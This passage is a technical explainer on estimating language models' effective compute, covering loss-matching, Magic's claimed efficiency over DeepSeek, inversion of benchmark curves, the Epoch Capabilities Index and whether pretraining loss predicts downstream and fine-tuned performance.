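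So even when effective compute is strictly matched on loss, it depends on the text used to measure that loss. Some conclusions hold across texts. Ivanov estimated how quickly the capability scores of open-weight models rise at a fixed perplexity and got similar results with code, web pages and mixed pretraining data. But a trend across many models can be stable even when the implied compute of any one model changes with the text.

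Overlap between the test text and the training data can also spoil a comparison. Paloma removed any training document that shared a paragraph with the test text, apart from very short paragraphs. It didn't do this for code, which consists largely of short lines that recur everywhere. Older estimates are more exposed to this problem. WikiText comes from Wikipedia, as does part of many later training sets, so some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may be memorisation. They think the gains are too large for changes in evaluation methods to explain. That is plausible for the overall direction of progress, but it gives less support for the exact rate.

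### Developers' claims

In September 2026 Magic claimed that its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. It hasn't released the models behind this claim. Magic matched loss, in bits per byte, on text it had held out of training. It trained models with roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, fitted a loss curve for each text, and found the point on each curve that matched each competitor's loss.

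DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has about 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so training it took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Magic's curve reaches DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with 48 times less compute. The table also includes a single Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro, bits per byte | Magic's 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP model, bits per byte | Magic's claimed compute saving |
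|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 48 times |
| Research papers, all subjects | 0.404 | 0.407 | 45 times |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 120 times |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 29 times |
| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 21 times |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 127 times |

The saving varies by a factor of six depending on the text. Magic's model predicts worked solutions to maths problems better than DeepSeek's does, but it predicts mathematics papers worse. Magic wants to build models for programming and AI research and gave less priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so the high figures for code and computer science partly reflect what it chose to train on. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote the worked solutions, so a low loss on them may partly reflect familiarity with AI-written text.

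Magic made the comparison more credible by filtering its training data for overlap with the test texts and having a separate company, Fireworks, check the measurements for the open models. Magic couldn't filter its competitors' training data, but any overlap there would make their losses look better and Magic's advantage look smaller. Outsiders still can't check the losses of Magic's own models.

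The figure of 48 applies only at the loss DeepSeek V4 Pro reached. At the loss of the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figure on the same code is 29. Magic also says that training a model as good as its largest one would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe and about $4 million with its own. Magic's largest model has a lower loss than any DeepSeek model in the comparison, so the estimate requires extrapolating DeepSeek's curve below the losses of those models.

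Magic didn't match models on task performance, but it did test them once, on 400 competition maths problems after a short period of reinforcement learning. The model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, which had roughly the same loss on code as DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved 31%, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. DeepSeek presumably used far more reinforcement learning, so the gap is weak evidence about the two base models. But it does mean that Magic's claim can't be read as "the same abilities for a fiftieth of the compute".

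For Meta's Muse Spark, Magic cites a 3.3-fold gain over Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. Magic doesn't say whether this figure comes from matching losses or tasks, and Muse Spark isn't among the base models whose losses it measured. Magic's own saving over Kimi K2 on code is 31-fold. The two figures are comparable only if they use the same measure, in which case they suggest that Magic's recipe is about nine times as efficient as Meta's (31 / 3.3).

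## Matching on benchmark scores by inverting a saturating curve

Measuring effective compute by benchmark score treats two models as equal if they solve the same share of the same problems. A benchmark score is closer than pretraining loss to what users and regulators care about, and it also reflects the effects of post-training.

Outsiders can also measure scores more easily than losses. Measuring a loss requires the probabilities that a model gives to tokens, which companies often don't reveal for their best models. Measuring a score requires only the model's answers, and whether an answer is right doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens.

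### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of this kind for image classification. They worked out how much less compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that set off a wave of interest in such networks by doing well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained newer networks from scratch and noted when each one first reached the target. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

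Reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

Every newer network that Hernandez and Brown tested reached the target accuracy, so they didn't need to fit a curve. Their result still depended heavily on the exact target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% after 62. If training had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, so lowering the target by a third of a percentage point would have changed the result by a factor of almost 1.5. The training schedule also mattered. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target on exactly the 31st pass, just after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate.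 Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Actual compute had grown about 300,000-fold, so efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 25. They applied a gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance to far larger training runs, which is valid only if the gain doesn't change with scale.

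Few developers would pay to scale up an old training recipe until it matches a new model, so researchers use a curve relating benchmark scores to compute to estimate how much would be needed.

### The inversion step by step

The usual curve is the S-shaped logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), stretched to fit between the benchmark's floor and ceiling:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(k(log₁₀C − m))

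Here m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model's score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. The calculation has four steps.

1. Test every model in the reference family on the benchmark, with the same prompts and settings.
2. Set the floor to the score that guessing would get and the ceiling to the best achievable score, then fit k and m to the results.
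3. Convert the new model's accuracy to a share of the available range, p = (accuracy − floor)/(ceiling − floor), and solve for compute: log₁₀C* = m + (1/k) × ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Estimate the error. With n questions, the standard error of the accuracy is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n). Dividing it by the slope of the curve at that point, (ceiling − floor) × k × p × (1 − p), gives the standard error of log₁₀C*.

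For example, a benchmark of 198 four-option questions might have a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 1, k = 2 and m = 24. A model that scores 62.5% is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so p = 0.5 and its implied compute is 10^24 FLOP. The accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and the curve at that score rises at 37.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the standard error of log₁₀C* is about 0.09, or a factor of 1.2 either way. For a model that scores 95%, p is 0.933 and the implied compute is 10^25.3 FLOP. The standard error of the accuracy falls to 1.5 points, but the slope falls further, to 9 points per tenfold increase, so the standard error of log₁₀C* grows to 0.17.

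| Score | Implied compute (FLOP) | Standard error of log₁₀C* | Change in implied compute if the ceiling is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10^22.7 | 0.35 | × 1.05 |
| 62.5% | 10^24.0 | 0.09 | × 1.1 |
| 80% | 10^24.5 | 0.10 | × 1.2 |
| 90% | 10^24.9 | 0.12 | × 1.5 |
| 95% | 10^25.3 | 0.17 | × 2.9 |
| 98% | 10^25.8 | 0.26 | no finite value |

The last column is more worrying. A ceiling of 0.97 corresponds to about six wrong answers in the key, which may go unnoticed. They barely affect the estimate for a model in the middle of the range, but at 95% they almost triple it and raise the standard error from 0.17 to 0.40. These figures keep k and m fixed. Refitting k and m would cancel part of the change if the reference family includes models that score near 95%.

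The standard errors in the table account for variation in which questions are on the test, but not for uncertainty in the fitted curve. An error in m shifts every estimate by the same amount, while an error in k has a larger effect farther from the midpoint. If k is off by 10%, the estimate at 62.5% doesn't change, but the estimate at 95% shifts by about 0.13 in log₁₀.

### Other errors in implied compute

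Near chance, luck affects scores more than ability does, so a score of 30% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, could come from a model trained with 10^22.7 FLOP or from one trained with far less. Some models score below the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral 7B scored 14% when Epoch AI tested it, and Epoch AI attributes such results to models failing to understand the question format. When a score is below chance, p is negative and the inversion has no solution.

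The reference family provides little evidence about the shape of the curve above its best score. If the best reference model scores 80%, the formula still produces an estimate of effective compute for a model that scores 95%, but this estimate depends mostly on the assumed ceiling and the choice of a logistic curve.

Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, raises a model's implied compute. Suppose a model would score 62.5% on unseen questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score rises to 70% and its implied compute to 1.6 times the correct value. If the reference models are contaminated instead, the new model's implied compute is too low.

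Prompting affects the result whenever the new model and the reference family are tested under different conditions. A clearer instruction about the answer format can raise the score of a model that could already answer the questions. Published scores often come from set-ups with different tools or numbers of attempts, and Epoch AI says its own work still needs better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons.

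Benchmark scores also depend on inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute and often scores higher. In data that Epoch AI published with its index, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems without extended reasoning and 71% with a budget of 32,000 tokens for it. The training was identical in both cases, but on a curve with a floor of zero and k = 2, the difference in scores would correspond to a factor of eight in training compute. Task-matched effective compute is therefore well defined only for a stated amount of inference compute, and the reference family needs the same amount or a clear rule for adjusting for the difference.

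### Predicting scores directly or through loss

The simplest way to get a reference curve is to fit accuracy directly to compute, but many researchers have instead fit loss to compute and then accuracy to loss. Meta's Llama 3 team did this with the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The first fit can use small models, which take little compute to train. The method works only if models with equal loss have equal accuracy, and it's hard to apply where no obvious loss corresponds to success, as when a program has to pass a set of tests.

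Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for going directly from compute to accuracy. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy, and the second fit adds its own error. The team, at Apple, implemented both methods on the same models and found that the direct one extrapolated better. Its formula is

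−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic compute axis. Solving it for compute gives C* = (A/(−log Q))^(1/α).

The experiments covered twelve benchmarks and 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. The team estimated the chance level for multiple-choice tests by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. It dropped runs that scored within five percentage points of chance, because these scores were noisy and distorted the fit. It then fitted the curves to runs that used 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points,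 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These are good predictions, but extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is much easier than the extrapolations that effective compute usually requires. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had tried a longer extrapolation, predicting the model's average success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

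It is also unsettled which formula is best. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is an average over questions that models learn to answer at different scales, so the shape of the curve depends on the mix of questions. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible one that allows a bend in the curve. The simpler formula had lower error on average, but each formula had lower error than the other on six of the twelve benchmarks.

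Small differences in the curve's shape matter when researchers invert it. In the 198-question example, the Apple team's formula can replace the logistic curve, with A and α chosen so that both curves pass through 62.5% at 10^24 FLOP with the same slope. A score of 95% then implies 10^25.6 FLOP instead of 10^25.3, almost twice as much, even though both curves could fit a reference family about equally well in the middle of the range.

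The direct approach can also account for some inference compute. For programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues modelled the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds as a function of training compute and the number of attempts. Extra attempts improved the pass rate faster for models with more training compute. The multiple of training compute equivalent to ten attempts therefore varies with the model's training compute, so correcting for extra attempts requires a curve fitted to both variables.

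### Inferring undisclosed training compute

Epoch AI found that, for models released in 2023 and 2024 and trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models scored close to chance. A slope of 12 points is about a third of the slope at the middle of the example curve, so the same error in score produces an error about three times as large in the logarithm of implied compute. A standard error of 3.4 points becomes a factor of 1.9 in implied compute.

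The slope isn't a proper reference curve because the models came from many developers with different recipes. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Inferring compute from these scores using that slope would imply that DeepSeek-V2 used between five and six times as much compute as GPT-4, when it used about a twentieth as much.

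Despite this scatter, Epoch AI has used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers have not disclosed it. It applies the inversion above to many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's score. It checks that the estimates stay similar when it leaves out some of the scores, and it also uses what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

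This procedure finds implied compute, which equals the compute the developer actually used only if the model's compute-equivalent gain is 1, meaning its recipe is exactly as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. If the recipe is three times as efficient, the estimate will be three times too high. To limit this error, Epoch AI recommends fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

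If two models' training recipes differed as much as those of DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, an estimate of compute from benchmark scores would need a much wider error margin than a factor of 3 either way, the narrowest that Epoch AI uses for compute. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark covers a narrow range. In the 198-question example, going from 30% to 95% takes a factor of about 440 in compute, and outside that range the estimates quickly become useless. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a:

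expected score = σ(a(θ − d))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

Models evaluated on several benchmarks link their scales. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a middling model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, the model must be 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. A weak model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a strong model that scores 50% on the hard one therefore differ by 20 points, even though they have no benchmark in common.

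This lets the index follow progress after a benchmark saturates. The first version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on the competition-style mathematics problems mentioned above. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 91% on those problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GSM8K can distinguish between weak models and FrontierMath between strong ones, and adding a harder benchmark can always extend the index upwards.

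The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so the 2025 paper estimated them together, choosing the values that minimised the squared errors. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and no information about release dates or training compute. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to compensate. Epoch AI therefore fixes the published scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

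Scores near zero remain a problem even when benchmarks are joined. If a new benchmark is so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores provide little evidence about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think this probably led their 2025 fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Once models start to do well on such a benchmark, its estimated difficulty can change, and so can the fitted scores of the models that took it.

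The index also assumes that a single number captures a model's capability, which inverting one benchmark doesn't require. The 2025 paper states outright that this assumption is false and adopts it for simplicity. Epoch AI justifies the index by the high agreement between benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of them. The assumption fits specialised models poorly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that they can be excellent in one field and still get a low ECI.

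### The Bayesian version of 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI began estimating the index with a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. It kept the formula for expected scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that capability lies on a single scale, so they don't include the chance that each model is better at different things. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

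Under the new noise assumption in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, observed scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and about 4 points at 95%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks are most informative. It then uses all of that model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

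The new version models noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces scores of 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the results.

The value substituted for a perfect score can affect a model's ECI. Suppose a model scores 100% on a benchmark with s = 0.1, and its expected score was either 95% or 99%. Replacing the 100% with 99.9% makes an expected score of 99% fit about nine times better than 95%, while replacing it with 99% makes the two fit equally well. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, those expected scores are more than 16 ECI points apart. The model's other scores limit how far its overall ECI can move, but saturated benchmarks still have some influence on it.

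### From the index to compute

An ECI score isn't an amount of compute, so task-matched effective compute still needs a reference family. Meta's Llama 3.1 models can serve as a rough one, since the three sizes followed nearly the same recipe. In an earlier release of the index, Epoch AI gave them these scores:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.6 |
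| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.1 |

The first version of GPT-4 scored 125.7, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter model, so its implied compute is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes its compute-equivalent gain about 0.4. On this measure, Meta's 2024 recipe was two to three times as efficient as OpenAI's earlier one.

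The conversion is less reliable at higher scores. ECI rises by 9.6 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller Llama models, but by only 3.7 between the two larger ones. One ECI point therefore corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in compute in the lower interval and 1.9 in the upper one. Three models are too few to tell whether the curve flattens or one of the scores is slightly off.

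DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.4, higher than every Llama 3.1 model. Extending the steeper slope gives an effective compute of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and extending the shallower one gives about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Without a larger model trained by the Llama 3.1 recipe, DeepSeek-V3's effective compute is uncertain by at least a factor of five.

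## Does pretraining loss determine benchmark performance?

Loss-matched and task-matched effective compute are the same number if a single curve converts loss into score for every model:

S(m) = h(L(m))

Suppose model m's benchmark score S(m) depends only on its pretraining loss L(m), so that S(m) = h(L(m)), where h always rises as loss falls. Let g(C) be the loss that the reference recipe reaches with training compute C. The recipe's score is then h(g(C)), and matching m on score means solving h(g(C)) = h(L(m)). Because h never takes the same value at two different losses, this requires g(C) = L(m), which is also the condition for matching m on loss. Both methods therefore give the same implied compute.

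A weaker condition is that models trained by the same recipe have the same score whenever they have the same loss, though the curve relating loss to score may differ between recipes. Loss then ranks the models within a recipe correctly. It still can't replace the score for measuring effective compute, which compares new recipes with a reference recipe. Suppose models trained by a new recipe score as well as reference models whose loss is 0.05 nats lower. By the Chinchilla estimates, a new model with a reducible loss of 0.25 nats then has a task-matched implied compute about 4.3 times its loss-matched implied compute.

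### Reaching the same loss by different routes

Testing even the weaker condition requires models that reach the same loss in different ways, such as a small model trained on many tokens and a large one trained on few. Within one recipe, loss falls and scores rise as compute grows, so plotting scores against loss gives a single curve whether or not loss determines the score.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, ran such a test on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The models shared a tokenizer and training data and ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The team measured the average accuracy of versions saved at different points in training on 74 multiple-choice tasks. The curves for the six sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity but diverged when plotted against training compute, with smaller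 models generally scoring higher than larger ones that had used the same compute. Loss therefore predicted the average score better than compute did, although scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more.

Models with equal perplexity still differed. Xia and colleagues generated text from tokens that a small OPT model rated as much more likely than a large one did. On this text, perplexity rose with model size.

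Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, all three sizes followed the same curve of score against pretraining loss. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start of training, with rank correlations between loss and score of −0.95 or stronger. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, the models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

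Some researchers had suggested that such thresholds appear only because a benchmark marks each answer right or wrong. Du and colleagues tested this on the exam questions by measuring the probability that the models gave to the correct option, and found that this probability was also flat above the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, but any threshold of this kind limits the equivalence because h is flat above it. Models with losses of 2.3 and 2.5, for example, have different loss-matched implied compute but no task-matched implied compute.

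The same team trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The result held on the eight easier benchmarks. On the four harder ones, all 28 models scored close to chance, so the evidence for those benchmarks comes from just three training runs.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They related the average error rate on 17 tasks to loss by

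error = ε − k × e^(−cL)

where ε, k and c are constants fitted separately for each training collection. They then used smaller models to predict the error rates of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute as all the runs behind the fit. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

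| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 80% | 29% | 15% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 26% | 5% | 14% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 82% | 26% | 17% |

The predictions of average performance are impressive but somewhat fragile. When the team left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The team had also picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because small models could already do them.

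These three studies mostly varied the number of parameters and tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested larger changes to the training recipe, all with the same 200 million tokens of training data. The changes included stronger regularization (penalties that discourage memorising), ensembles that combine several models, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. The researchers chose their best recipes by loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end of the project. Error rates on three easy tests followed much the same pattern as the losses. This is some evidence that the curve relating loss to benchmark performance can stay the same when the training method changes, if the data stays fixed.

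### Changing the training data

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. They trained 528 models on six data sets, some of them entirely code and others with almost none. For a given training set and test text, the two losses followed

L_test = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

L_train is the loss on held-out text from the same source as the training set, and L_test is the loss on the other text. E_train and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on this data could reach on each text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much compute as any in the fit.

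The shape of the curve depends on how the two texts are related. Models trained on ordinary web text improve less and less on code as their web-text loss falls. On many benchmark questions, the loss on the correct answer instead falls faster as the training loss approaches its floor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare material in the training data, which only larger or longer-trained models learn.

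E_test can also be much higher than the loss a model trained directly on the test text would reach. If the reference family was trained only on web text, a code-trained model's implied compute on code may therefore be undefined.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training recipe move these curves. They compared models that differed in one part, such as the data or the tokenizer, and checked whether the losses fell on the same curve. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Some were versions of models with roughly 400 million parameters that they trained themselves, and the rest were versions of models that others had released.

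Changing the training data moved the curve most, although removing duplicates from The Pile, a large public text collection, did not move it. Changing the tokenizer had a moderate effect, and the curve shifted even between two versions of one tokenizer that marked the start and end of a text differently. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, moved the curve only slightly. Model size, the amount of text a model can read at once and the optimizer settings had almost no effect.

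A slight difference can matter for effective compute. Suppose a new architecture lowers K by 10%, with κ equal to 1 and the rest of the formula unchanged. At the same training loss, its reducible loss on the test questions is 10% lower, which corresponds to about twice the compute by the Chinchilla exponent. A shift of that size could be hard to see on a plot that covers the whole range of losses.

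The benchmark score that goes with a given loss depends on the held-out text used to measure loss, as well as on the training data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed the models that Gadre's team had trained on C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4's web text, models with the same loss got about the same HellaSwag score, whichever dataset they were trained on. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is presumably because RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers loss on code without helping on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on web text, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on code.

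### From the probability of the right answer to a score

The loss-to-loss studies measured the loss on the correct answer to each benchmark question. A benchmark score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this dependence for multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

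The evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written, and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 is right if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

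More training can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss improves. Suppose the correct option's probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, and one wrong option's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model now picks the wrong option. Such changes are plausible because wrong options often resemble right ones in subject and style, so a better model assigns both a higher probability. Xia and colleagues found that in OPT, the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together for much of training, and accuracy improved when the two began to diverge.

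Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total probability of the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The researchers argue that fluctuations in the probability of wrong options don't cancel out when averaged over questions, because extra probability on a wrong option matters only if that option can compete with the right one.

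Loss could still determine the average score within one training recipe if the probabilities of wrong answers also change regularly with loss. The overlapping OPT curves suggest that they roughly do. There is less reason to expect this across recipes, because different training data can teach a model different mistakes. The Mamba result needs cautious interpretation because it concerns the loss on correct answers, which fell smoothly on ARC-Challenge and one other benchmark while the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

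Lourie and colleagues also examined how often a simple curve relates loss to score. Of the 46 tasks in Gadre's full set, only 18 (39%) came close to the expected formula. Scores on the others jumped suddenly, showed no trend, were very noisy, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss improved. The 39% figure probably understates how often loss determines the score, because a sudden jump can still happen at the same loss for every model. The models were also small, and many of the tasks may have been too hard for them. But scores that rise and then fall are a problem for effective compute, because two different losses then correspond to the same score.

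Details of the test matter too. CommonsenseQA scores fluctuated as loss changed in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in results from another group, which used more answer choices and somewhat different models.

### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

The scores so far come from base models. Most people use models that have been post-trained, and post-training can affect two base models differently even if they have the same loss.

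Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed how much downstream performance can differ between models with the same pretraining loss in an artificial setting. They generated sentences from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers to fill in missing words and then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify grammatical features of the sentences.

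| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor did worst because its outputs are only probabilities, which don't organise the information in a way the classifier can easily use. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of generated text. The models were transformers for two of these and LSTMs for the third.

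This proves that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but it is weak evidence about how large the problem is in practice. The two transformers were within about 0.3% of the lowest possible loss, while *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model about 5% above its lowest possible loss, and most models are probably farther away. Also, nobody would deliberately train a commercial model to be harder to use.

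Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. After fine-tuning, models with lower pretraining loss usually did better on reasoning tasks, but in three of the five groups tested, some models with lower loss did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found no effect of weight decay on the loss curves of base models. Both results can be true if weight decay mainly affects how well a model responds to further training.

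The amount of pretraining can matter in the same way. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored 2–3% lower on several tests than the 2.3-trillion version. It scored about the same as the 1.5-trillion version, so the second half of the pretraining compute brought no clear gain in these scores. A reference curve built from them would rise and then fall, so some scores would correspond to two different amounts of compute.

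To find the cause, the team trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at a fixed learning rate it did more damage to what these models had learned. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighs the benefit of further pretraining. Lowering the learning rate reduces the damage but can limit what the model learns from fine-tuning.

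Liu's team had also linked a model's usefulness to how sensitive it is to changes in its parameters. But in their experiments, longer training made models less sensitive and more useful, whereas it had the opposite effect on OLMo-1B. This may be because their models had already almost reached the lowest possible loss, while OLMo-1B's loss was still falling. In both cases, the loss alone wasn't enough to determine how sensitive the model was.

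OLMo-1B was trained on an extreme amount of data for its size, about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo after the same number of tokens, which is about 430 per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between the two, at about 670 tokens per active parameter, so it isn't clear whether the effect matters for leading models.

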